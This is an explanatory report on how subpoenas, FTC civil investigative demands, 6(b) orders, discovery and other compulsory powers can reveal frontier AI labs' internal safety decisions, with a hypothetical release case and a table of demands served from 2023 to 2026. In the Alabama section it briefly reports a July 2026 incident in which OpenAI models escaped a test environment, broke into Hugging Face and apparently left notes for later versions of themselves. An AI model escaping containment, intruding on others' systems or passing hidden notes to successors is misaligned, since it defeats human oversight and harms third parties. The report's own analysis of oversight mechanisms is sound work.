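# Subpoenas and other compulsory demands as a way to learn how frontier AI labs handle safety

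## What is a compulsory demand, and what are the other ways to learn about a lab's safety decisions?

A compulsory demand is an order to produce records, answer questions or testify, and a company that refuses one risks a legal penalty. Courts, legislatures, prosecutors and government agencies send these orders to all kinds of businesses, now including the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on October 14, 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, seeking documents about security incidents and safeguards. Such orders matter to anyone studying AI safety because most of the evidence about how these companies weigh danger is in their own files.

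A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, treats frontier models as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different products. Its examples from March 2025 came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Those models are long out of date, but the main companies are mostly the same.

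### What a risk decision leaves on file

An internal risk decision is a choice people inside a lab make about a known or suspected danger, such as whether to run a test, release a model, or overrule a colleague who objects. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on severe risks, a panel of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the panel can advise approving a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how often leadership rejects the panel's advice.

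A decision of this sort usually leaves written records. There are test results, often from several runs under different conditions. There may be a slide deck for the committee that approves releases, and minutes if anyone took them. Staff argue in chat channels about whether a test was fair, and someone may email an objection to a manager. There are also drafts of the public safety report, which for a new model is normally a system card that describes the model's abilities, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards it added. Part of the decision goes unrecorded because people settled it by talking.

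Outsiders rarely see any of this except the last draft. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most of what the world knows about developers' practices comes from what developers deliberately disclose, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law requires it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss several ordinary reasons labs hold back the rest. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it, and details of how a lab uses its own models can help a competitor. They think labs can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or auditors in confidence. They also concede that a developer may simply not want to share evidence that its safeguards are weak. This case is awkward because those are the records an outsider would most like to read.

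A published safety report can be accurate and still leave out important parts of how a lab made a decision, such as a test run that the lab dropped, a paragraph that a reviewer struck out or the name of the person who said no. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and reviews labs' safety claims, examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey that Anthropic cited was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. A careful reader of the public version might have reached the same view. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on five passages missing from that version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, all of which Anthropic had agreed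 to share.

Sworn testimony can include information that a system card has no place for. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, gave a deposition, which is sworn questioning that lawyers conduct outside the courtroom. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Dupré (2026) recounts her testimony that Altman, the chief executive, had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered no. This is one witness's account, in a case brought by the owner of a rival lab.

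### The channels

A subpoena is one of several legal forms of compulsory demand. A court, legislature, prosecutor or agency issues it to obtain documents or testimony. The issuer decides what to ask for, and the recipient's own lawyers search the files and first judge what fits the request.

A civil investigative demand, or CID, is an order that an agency sends before any lawsuit. The U.S. Code (2011) allows the FTC to use one to obtain documents, physical objects, testimony and written answers to questions. The written answers are the main difference from a subpoena, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its powers. Both can require a company to hand over existing documents, but a CID can also require it to write new answers, so saying that it has no document on a subject is not a complete reply. The October 2026 demands took this form because the FTC's consumer protection staff may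 use only CIDs to investigate unfair or deceptive practices (FTC, 2025). Journalists often call CIDs subpoenas, as the headline on Curi's story did. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a single commissioner can issue a CID once the Commission has passed a resolution authorising compulsory orders.

A 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, requires companies to file special reports with the FTC about their conduct, practices and management. The FTC often uses these orders to study an industry, without planning a lawsuit. The agency chooses the questions, the companies answer in writing, and the agency may later publish parts of what it learns.

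Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other side and outsiders to give evidence. The opposing lawyers choose what to request, and the judge settles disputes, including those about what the public may see. Discovery sometimes reveals written objections by staff. In *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns*, Moren (2026) relays an example from a copyright case. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, had repeatedly warned in internal documents that taking news articles to train AI was "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions". His warning was unrelated to safety, but similar documents could contain safety objections.

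The other channels don't require an order addressed to a particular company. Voluntary disclosure is information that a company chooses to release, such as a system card or a post about an incident, and the company controls all of it. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR, that test models or review safety claims. They reach their own conclusions, but usually depend on the access the lab grants.

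Under mandatory reporting, a statute requires a company to report information on a fixed schedule or after a specified event. The legislature decides which topics the report must cover, and the company writes it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, the press or the public. The insider decides what to disclose, but can disclose only what he or she has seen. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as laws that forbid retaliation against people who make such reports.

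### Six tests for comparing them

No channel is best at everything, and the comparison depends on what an outsider wants to know. Six questions cover most of it.

1. **Who chooses the material?** The company selects what goes into a system card, and an investigator selects what goes into a CID. The investigator's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a request has to describe the records it covers and an outsider may not know that they exist.

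2. **How deep does it go?** A summary is the shallowest layer and the raw records lie below it. Deeper still is the memory of the people who were in the room, which only testimony or a whistleblower can supply.

3. **Does lying carry a penalty?** A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. Nobody swears to a system card. The law does not ignore it altogether, though, since the FTC can treat a material statement that is likely to mislead consumers as a deceptive practice. With a report to a regulator the practical difficulty is catching the lie: Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders without access to a lab's internal models can hardly check what it reports about them.

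4. **How fast does it arrive?** The range is enormous. Under SB 53 a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the jury heard Murati's recorded testimony in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026).

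5. **Who gets to read it?** Anyone can read a system card. FTC investigations are generally non-public, and the quarterly summaries that New York's RAISE Act requires are confidential. The deeper the material, the fewer people tend to see it.

6. **What does it do to candour inside the company?** People who expect a record to be used against them may write less, say less or avoid studying the problem. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Demands are the obvious suspect but not the only one: Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could also discourage labs from examining themselves too closely.

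Only the last question concerns future records. A channel could do well on the first five questions and still leave fewer records for the next investigator to find.

### One release decision, seen through each channel

Suppose a lab is about to release a model. Its published policy requires extra safeguards before release for any model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The model scores 66 on the first run. An engineer rewrites the prompts, removes some questions he considers badly worded, and gets 57. In a chat channel, a biologist on the testing team objects that the removed questions were the hardest.

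The release committee meets two days later with only the second score on its slide. On the way in, the chief executive tells the chair that the launch date will not move. One member asks for a third run, and the chair says there is no time. The minutes read "approved, with monitoring". A draft of the system card mentions both runs, and a company lawyer comments on it by email. The published version accurately gives the second score as 57, below the threshold.

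| Channel | What would probably surface | What would probably stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The system card, with the score of 57 | The first run and every objection |
| Third-party evaluator | Both scores, if the evaluator asks about earlier runs and the lab agrees to answer | The argument in the committee |
| Mandatory reporting | The policy with its threshold, and a summary of risks if staff also use the model internally; no incident report, because nothing has gone wrong yet | The gap between the two runs |
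| Whistleblowing | The biologist's message and the list of removed questions | The committee meeting, which she did not attend |
| CID | Both runs, the minutes, the chat thread, the drafts, and a written answer on who removed the questions | The lawyer's email |
| 6(b) order | An account of how the lab runs and repeats its tests, perhaps next to the same account from its rivals | This particular decision |
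| Subpoena or discovery | The same documents as the CID, plus the chair's sworn account of the meeting | The lawyer's email, and whatever the witnesses have forgotten |

The lawyer's email stays hidden because of privilege, the legal right to withhold certain communications, especially those with lawyers. In a lawsuit, the public might not see the rest either, because a judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see the evidence.

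The table makes compulsory demands look more useful than they are in one respect, because somebody has to think of sending one. An investigator who has read only the system card sees a score below a threshold and has little reason to ask about earlier runs. The biologist could supply a reason, but she would be taking a risk. Many whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law, Bommasani and colleagues note, and a lab that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any. She also might not know whom to tell. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) builds one of its scenarios around a lab where worried employees don't know whom in government to contact. The paper proposes regular official interviews with lab staff, a hotline answered by trained people, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, as in nuclear power plants. Any of these could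 alert an official to the removed questions before anyone drafts a demand.

The chief executive's remark on the way into the meeting is the hardest item to recover. No document contains it, so a request for documents will miss it, however well worded. It will come out only if the chair repeats it, either as a whistleblower or when questioned under oath.

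## Who can compel a frontier lab to answer, and what limits that power?

Suppose the biologist from the invented release decision tells a lawyer at the FTC what happened. The lawyer now knows to ask about a first test run and some removed questions, but can't walk into the lab and read its chat channels. The FTC has to send a civil investigative demand, and the lab gets several chances during that process to narrow it.

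### From resolution to contempt

The Commission must first pass a resolution, which may be an "omnibus" one that covers a whole category of conduct. A single commissioner can then sign the demand, so the commissioners may never vote on the particular company.

Under the U.S. Code, the FTC can send a compulsory demand to any individual or company that it has reason to believe may have documents or information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, or to antitrust violations. It doesn't have to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing, so a lab's cloud provider, an outside evaluator or a former employee could receive a demand about the lab's conduct. The demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law applies, and it must describe each class of documents clearly enough for the recipient to identify them.

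An investigator can serve, or formally deliver, the demand by handing it to an executive, leaving it at the company's main office, or sending it by registered or certified mail. The FTC can also serve a company abroad, though an American court can enforce the demand only if it has jurisdiction over that company.

The lab's lawyers then have 14 days from receipt to meet FTC staff, in person or by telephone, unless an official excuses them or allows up to 30 more days. They must bring people who understand how the lab keeps its records. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2012) made this meeting a condition of any later challenge. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the Commission will normally ignore any objection the lab did not raise at the meeting.

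Most of the bargaining happens at this meeting and in the calls that follow. Senior FTC officials can change the terms in writing without going back to the commissioners. The 2025 text of the rules on CustomsMobile (2025), a legal reference site, adds the agency's chief technology officer to those who can do so. A lab might offer to search fewer people's accounts, cover a shorter period, or send the committee papers now and the chat logs later. In a blog post for businesses, the FTC has described narrowing and deferring requests as routine.

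These seemingly technical concessions can determine what the FTC learns. In the invented case, the lab could offer the files of everyone on the release committee. The offer would sound generous but miss the biologist's objection, because she wasn't on the committee. The lab's lawyers can find out where her message is, while the FTC's lawyers will know only if she has told them.

A lab that can't get acceptable terms may petition the Commission to limit or cancel ("quash") the demand. It must file within 20 days of service or by the date the material is due, whichever comes first, unless officials extend the deadline. The petition can be up to 5,000 words, and the Commission should rule within 40 days of filing. Meanwhile, the deadline for handing over material is paused only for the disputed requests, and the lab has to keep working on the rest.

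Petitions have two drawbacks for a company. The commissioners who decide them lead the agency that sent the demand. The petition and the ruling also go on the public record, except for any passages the FTC agrees to keep confidential, so a lab that petitions may reveal the investigation to customers and investors who hadn't heard of it.

When the lab hands over documents, someone with knowledge of the search must swear that the lab has produced everything the demand requires. The lab must also answer each written question under oath or give its reasons for objecting. If the FTC wants testimony from the lab itself, it lists the subjects and the lab picks people to speak for it. Their answers bind the lab, and they must cover what the lab knows or could reasonably find out, which helps when the people who made a decision have since left.

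The lab may withhold privileged documents, but it must list them in a log. Each entry gives the date, the authors and recipients, the kind of document and the facts that justify withholding it, with an asterisk next to every lawyer's name. In the hypothetical case, the log might show that a company lawyer emailed colleagues about the draft system card two days before release. The FTC couldn't read the email, but it could ask the recipients what else happened that day.

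If the lab refuses, the FTC has to go to a federal district court, because the CID statute sets no fine for ignoring a demand. The judge can order the lab to comply, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. According to the FTC post, the agency filed 12 such suits between February 2016 and July 2018. Eleven had ended by the time of the post, and in each one either the court enforced the demand or the recipient complied and settled. That record is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the FTC chose which cases to bring and most of the targets were obscure firms that had missed deadlines, cooperated only partly or failed to respond at all. A frontier lab would more likely answer most of the questions and fight over a few.

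An investigation can also end without an announcement. If the FTC's staff send a company nothing in writing for twelve months, the company no longer has to preserve records for that demand, even if nobody has told it the investigation is over.

### What a judge will check

A lab that refuses a demand is relying on a judge to find something wrong with the demand, but two old Supreme Court cases leave judges few grounds for doing so.

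In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a federal labour official wanted a newspaper publisher's records to learn whether it was breaking wage and hour law. The publisher objected that the official was fishing for evidence without having charged it with anything, and it wanted a ruling on whether the law covered it before it produced any records. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the official. The Court reasoned that an order to produce records is not a physical search, so the official didn't need the probable cause that a search warrant requires. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation for a lawful purpose and that the request was relevant and specific enough. The official could investigate whether the law covered the publisher without first proving that it did.

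The Court also confirmed that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination. An executive can't refuse to hand over company records on the ground that they would incriminate him.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). A court had ordered a group of salt producers to give up unfair methods of competition, and they had filed a report on their compliance. The FTC then demanded more detailed reports, although it had no evidence that anyone had broken the order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, even assuming for the sake of argument that it was a "fishing expedition," as the companies claimed. It compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not."

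Judges still apply the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morton Salt* decision, under which a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A company can also argue that compliance would be too burdensome, but under *FTC v. Texaco*, a 1977 appeals court decision, it has to show that the demand threatens to disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business. That is hard for a large company with its own lawyers and searchable files. In a comment to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, FTC staff sensibly argued that because judges defer so much, agencies should restrain themselves when they write demands.

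A frontier lab's most promising objection to a demand is probably that it is too indefinite. A request for "all documents relating to safety" would invite that objection, since a large part of the lab's work relates to safety in some way. A request for every run of a named test on a named model is much harder to resist.

Even a good objection usually narrows a demand rather than defeating it. Judges expect a company to ask the agency for reasonable terms before complaining to a court, which the salt producers had not done. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, a company generally can't challenge a demand in court until the agency asks a court to enforce it. The FTC also has reasons to compromise, because a court fight takes months and its staff have to read whatever the company sends. So the two sides usually negotiate, and the lab's lawyers know much more about the files than the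 FTC does.

### Catastrophic risk under consumer-protection law

An FTC inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, which causes a particular problem for AI safety. Congress has not given the FTC a mandate over catastrophic risk from AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. To investigate that risk, the FTC therefore has to present it as possible deception or unfairness.

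The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in 2023. *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes questions about the "safety challenges" that OpenAI had listed in its GPT-4 system card. These included the spread of weapons and the discovery of security flaws, as well as more ordinary consumer problems such as false statements about people. The firm thought the FTC wanted to learn about a new technology and possibly find evidence that OpenAI's public statements were wrong or that its products were harming people.

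The FTC can treat some safety failures as deception, because it counts misleading omissions as well as misleading statements. In the invented case, the lab reported only the rerun that fell below its published threshold. If the lab had told customers that it followed its own policy, the FTC could ask whether that was misleading. But this depends on the lab having made a promise. A lab that publishes no threshold gives the FTC less to challenge, which may lead some labs to promise less.

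A practice can be unfair even if it breaks no promise. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test fits a security failure that exposes customers' data. It is harder to apply to a small chance of a disaster, because "likely" is hard to show and most of the victims may never have used the product. It is even harder to apply to a model that only the lab's own staff use.

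These difficulties matter less while the FTC is investigating, because it only has to show that its questions are relevant. They matter more when it wants to act on the answers, and they probably also affect what it asks. A lawyer building a deception case will want to know what the lab told its customers, and may be less interested in how the directors weighed a danger that the lab never discussed in public.

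Senator Ted Cruz objected to the FTC's demand to OpenAI in a September 2023 letter to the agency's chair, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published. Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, argued that Congress had never authorised the FTC to police AI and that the law required more than "fearmongering and fanciful speculation". He wrote that the FTC had traditionally acted against harmful uses of a product rather than its design, and he compared the new approach to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call list. He also thought that questions about bias and misinformation in training data would lead the FTC to police constitutionally protected speech. He asked whether the FTC already had evidence that OpenAI had broken the law when it sent the demand.

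The statute contradicts Cruz on that last question. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant information, which is a much lower bar than reason to believe it broke the law. Cruz described the requirement more or less correctly elsewhere in the letter. His broader claim, that the FTC Act doesn't reach the design of AI models, could succeed as a defence if the FTC sued over a model's design. But under *Oklahoma Press*, a company usually can't refuse to produce records because it disputes what the law covers.

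The argument about speech is stronger, since an agency can't use a lawful power to punish lawful speech. It works better against questions about misinformation than against questions about hacking or weapons. In any case, the FTC under President Trump's appointees has not taken the narrow view, as its October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic show.

### Who else can ask

Several other bodies can compel a lab to answer, and some of them don't need a consumer at all.

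| Power | What it can cover | What the law requires first | What refusal can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Unfair or deceptive practices, and antitrust violations | Reason to believe the recipient may have relevant information | A court order, then contempt |
| FTC 6(b) order | A company's organisation, conduct, practices and management | A Commission order, but no suspected violation | A court order, and a daily fine after 30 days' grace |
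| State consumer-protection subpoena | Deceptive trade practices, and in many states unfair ones | Grounds under state law, usually a suspected violation | Usually a state court order, then contempt |
| California's supervision of charities | Whether OpenAI's nonprofit is serving its charitable purpose | A charity with a link to California | A court order or a lawsuit |
| Congressional subpoena | Anything on which Congress could legislate | The backing of a committee's majority or its chair | Prosecution or a civil suit, usually after a vote of the chamber |
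| EU AI Act request | General-purpose AI models, including their systemic risks | A stated legal basis and purpose | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A 6(b) order is the FTC's best way to ask labs about catastrophic risk. When salt producers argued that section 6 was only for general economic surveys, the Supreme Court found no such limit in its wording. The FTC could ask every frontier lab how often its leaders overrule safety staff, without suggesting that any lab had broken the law. However, it can't use these orders to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The fine for not complying starts 30 days after the FTC sends a notice of default and, at recent rates, comes to several hundred dollars a day. That is negligible for a frontier lab, so the threat of a court order matters much more.

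State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws without the FTC's permission. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued under the state's deceptive trade practices law (section 8-19-9 of the Alabama Code), orders OpenAI to produce records about a July 2026 incident in which its models broke into other organisations' computers. The requests have little to do with advertising or sales, so this is another case of a consumer law being used to investigate safety. If OpenAI has destroyed a requested document, it must say who destroyed it, when and why. It must also update its answers as new material turns up. A lab may face several such subpoenas at once, with different questions and deadlines.

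California has an additional power over OpenAI because a charity controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments. One was that the for-profit company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholder returns, on safety and security questions. California law lets the attorney general question people under oath and demand records to find out whether a charity is serving its purpose. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a reckless release could be relevant even if the company hadn't misled any customers. This power is unusually well suited to safety questions, but it doesn't extend to companies that no charity controls, such as Google and Meta.

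Congress can investigate the widest range of subjects. A committee can look into almost anything that might bear on future legislation, "no matter how remote" the connection, as the federal trial judge Holtzoff wrote in *United States v. Bryan* (1947). The modern test comes from *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about House subpoenas for President Trump's financial records. The Supreme Court held that a congressional subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose. Congress can't use one to prosecute somebody or to expose private affairs just to expose them. The Court added four stricter considerations for a president's personal papers, such as whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, but these don't apply to a lab. A committee drafting a bill on AI safety would have little trouble meeting the ordinary test.

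A congressional committee would have trouble enforcing a subpoena if the lab refused to comply. The full House or Senate can vote to refer a witness for criminal contempt, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. In the House investigation of the January 6 attack, the department prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro for defying subpoenas and declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino.

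Congress can go to court instead, but this is slow. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, in October 2015, and a judge did not order him to comply until August 2016. A House subpoena also lapses when the two-year Congress ends, so a lab that received one in early December 2026 might wait out the month or so it had left.

Whether anyone sends a subpoena at all depends on politics. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath about a run of security incidents. As The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains, members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. They sent letters instead, including one asking OpenAI 23 questions, which the company was free to ignore.

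The European Union has the only power in the table that lawmakers wrote with advanced AI models in mind. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the documentation the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. For the most capable models, this includes information on how the provider assesses and reduces "systemic" risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers to things such as public health and security.

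If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or to the source code. An official who could rerun the dangerous-biology test would not need to rely on the lab's account of the first two runs. Article 101 sets fines for giving incorrect or misleading information, refusing access, or breaking the Act's other rules.

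These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with those duties. Articles 91 and 92 don't let the Commission question employees under oath, so the chief executive's remark to the committee chair would probably stay hidden.

### When a demand is retaliation

Officials may sometimes issue a demand to punish the recipient rather than to get information, because answering it takes money and staff time even if no further action follows. The main limit on using demands this way is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and association.

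The clearest recent cases involve Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press. In 2023 it reported that advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then opened investigations and demanded its records. Federal judges in Washington blocked both demands as probable retaliation for the group's journalism, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). A judge issued the injunction against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, in April 2024, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in May 2025.

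That same month the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand of its own. It covered, among other things, the group's budgets, every study it had done of advertising on social media, and the data and code needed to repeat those studies (D.C. Circuit order, 2025). Media Matters sued before the FTC tried to enforce the demand, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it on August 15, 2025. She found that the group was likely to show that the FTC would not have sent the demand if it had not wanted to retaliate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

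The appeals court refused by two votes to one to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. It heard the appeal on April 13, 2026. A week later the FTC announced that it had withdrawn the demand and asked to drop the case, which the court dismissed on May 4. Media Matters never had to comply, but because the FTC withdrew the demand, the appeals court never gave a final ruling on whether it was lawful.

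A related Supreme Court case began in 2023, when New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion, for information about its donors. The state argued that First Choice had suffered no injury yet because no state court had ordered it to comply. On April 29, 2026, all nine justices disagreed. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026) explains their holding that the demand for donors' names itself injured the group's freedom of association, so the group could go straight to federal court. The ruling was only about the right to sue. Americans United for Life's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), a note by a group that supported First Choice, acknowledges that the challenge to the subpoena itself still had to go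 back to the trial court.

King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a potentially powerful new tool for anyone who receives a subpoena or CID, especially one that burdens speech or association. But a frontier lab would struggle to use it against most safety demands, because test scores and incident logs don't reveal donors. A lab that had criticised the government could claim retaliation, as Media Matters did, though it would have to show that the criticism was the real cause of the demand. That would be harder if its models had just broken into another company's computers, since the agency would have an obvious reason to ask questions.

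Outside evaluators and advocacy groups may benefit more from these limits than the labs do. They can receive a civil investigative demand just because they may hold relevant information. Many of them depend on donors and publish criticism of companies or officials, and they have less money for lawyers. Even winning in court may not end the matter. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the FTC had sued a transgender health nonprofit one month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. In a lawsuit, the FTC can seek documents through discovery, including some that a judge had stopped it from demanding.

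## What have frontier labs been compelled to hand over so far?

American officials have served at least nine sets of compulsory demands on frontier labs since 2023, most of them on OpenAI. Very little of what the labs handed over has become public. Outsiders can read some of the officials' questions, one FTC report about business deals, and two lawsuits that states filed after sending subpoenas. The most revealing evidence about a safety decision came from Elon Musk's private lawsuit, in which safety was a side issue.

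| Date | Sender and recipient | Main subject | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC to OpenAI | Personal data, and false statements about people | The questions, through a leak |
| January 2024 | FTC to OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies | Investments and partnerships | A staff report a year later |
| September 2025 | FTC to OpenAI and six other companies | Companion chatbots and children | The questions |
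| April 2026 | Florida to OpenAI | Users who threaten to harm themselves or others | A lawsuit in June |
| June 12, 2026 | A group of states to OpenAI | The safety of ChatGPT's users | Press descriptions of the questions |
| August 20, 2026 | Alabama to OpenAI | The July 2026 intrusion | The full text of the subpoena |
| September 30, 2026 | California to OpenAI | The intrusion and the security of OpenAI's models | A lawsuit in November |
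| October 14, 2026 | FTC to OpenAI and Anthropic | Security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | An anonymous source's description |
| October 26, 2026 | FTC to executives at Anthropic and people at other AI companies | Testimony | The fact that the FTC sent them |

### Demands about chatbot users

The FTC's 2023 demand is public only because someone leaked it to the *Washington Post*, which released a partly redacted copy. *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI*, an analysis by the law firm Mintz, counts 49 questions and 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data, or had harmed people's reputations by letting ChatGPT make false statements about them. Much of the list is typical of a privacy investigation, such as where the training data came from, how OpenAI kept personal information out of it, and how a security incident in March 2023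 briefly exposed some users' data. But the FTC also asked how OpenAI assessed a product's safety before launch, and the answer would have given the agency a sworn account of how the company decided that a model was ready.

The leak revealed the FTC's questions but none of OpenAI's answers. The FTC can drop an investigation without announcing it, so even three years without a published finding wouldn't show whether those answers had satisfied the agency.

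The FTC's next two sets of demands were 6(b) orders. In January 2024 it asked Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about the first three companies' investments in the last two, and its staff published a report in January 2025. The report described how the deals worked, including the investors' rights and the labs' commitments to spend money on their investors' cloud services. The inquiry had little to do with safety, but it is the clearest case of a demand on a frontier lab leading to a public account of the answers.

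In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they approved chatbot characters, how they made money from people's use of the chatbots, and how they enforced age limits. Because all seven got the same questions, the FTC can compare their testing. The public may wait a long time for the comparison, because an earlier 6(b) study of social media and video companies took almost four years to produce a report.

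States began sending their own demands in 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, subpoenaed OpenAI in April about how it handles users who threaten to harm themselves or others. GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats* describes a civil investigation running alongside a criminal one. Uthmeier sued the company and Altman in early June.

On June 12 a larger group of states sent OpenAI a subpoena about ChatGPT's users. *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general led the group, and ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* names Colorado as another leader. The states asked for records on advertising, how OpenAI keeps people using the service, health and consumer data, and its policies for minors and older adults. OpenAI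 said it would respond "constructively", according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

The states may also have asked for records closer to a safety team's decisions than those on that list. Hoodline's *New York Legal Blitz Puts San Francisco's OpenAI on the Hot Seat* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' stories, adds product plans, notes from testing and safety teams, and messages about changes to models. It also mentions questions about whether OpenAI's incentives had pushed its models towards flattering or dangerous replies. If the summary is right, the states could learn what staff had warned about before a release. I wouldn't put much weight on the summary without the text of the subpoena.

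### Alabama's sixteen requests

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials then shifted their questions from chatbot users to how OpenAI runs its tests. Alabama published the full text of its subpoena.

On August 20, Katherine Robertson, chief counsel in the Alabama Attorney General's Office, issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which gave OpenAI 25 days to respond. The subpoena's 16 requests fall into four groups.

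| Subject | Requests | What Alabama wants |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 1–4, 7, 10 | Who took part, which systems the models touched, how OpenAI found out, what the unreleased model was, and who suffered losses |
| Safety measures | 5, 6, 14, 16 | The protections around the test, OpenAI's general rules for testing, and its other tests of advanced hacking |
| Other incidents | 11–13, 15 | Other break-ins, other uses of exposed passwords or accounts, and notes that models left for later versions of themselves |
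| Staff objections | 8, 9 | Everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and the related documents |

Alabama used OpenAI's own published account of the event to write the subpoena. The subpoena defines the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on August 6, so later edits couldn't change what the subpoena covered. Requests 15 and 16 quote phrases from the same post. Request 13, about the notes, quotes a Reuters story that relied on unnamed sources. A good part of the subpoena therefore asks for the records behind what OpenAI or its insiders had already revealed.

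The requests about staff objections go further. They have no start date, and they cover concerns about any model testing, whether or not it had anything to do with July. In the invented release decision, the biologist's chat message about the removed questions would fall squarely within them. (Whether asking for such people's names discourages them from objecting is a separate problem.)

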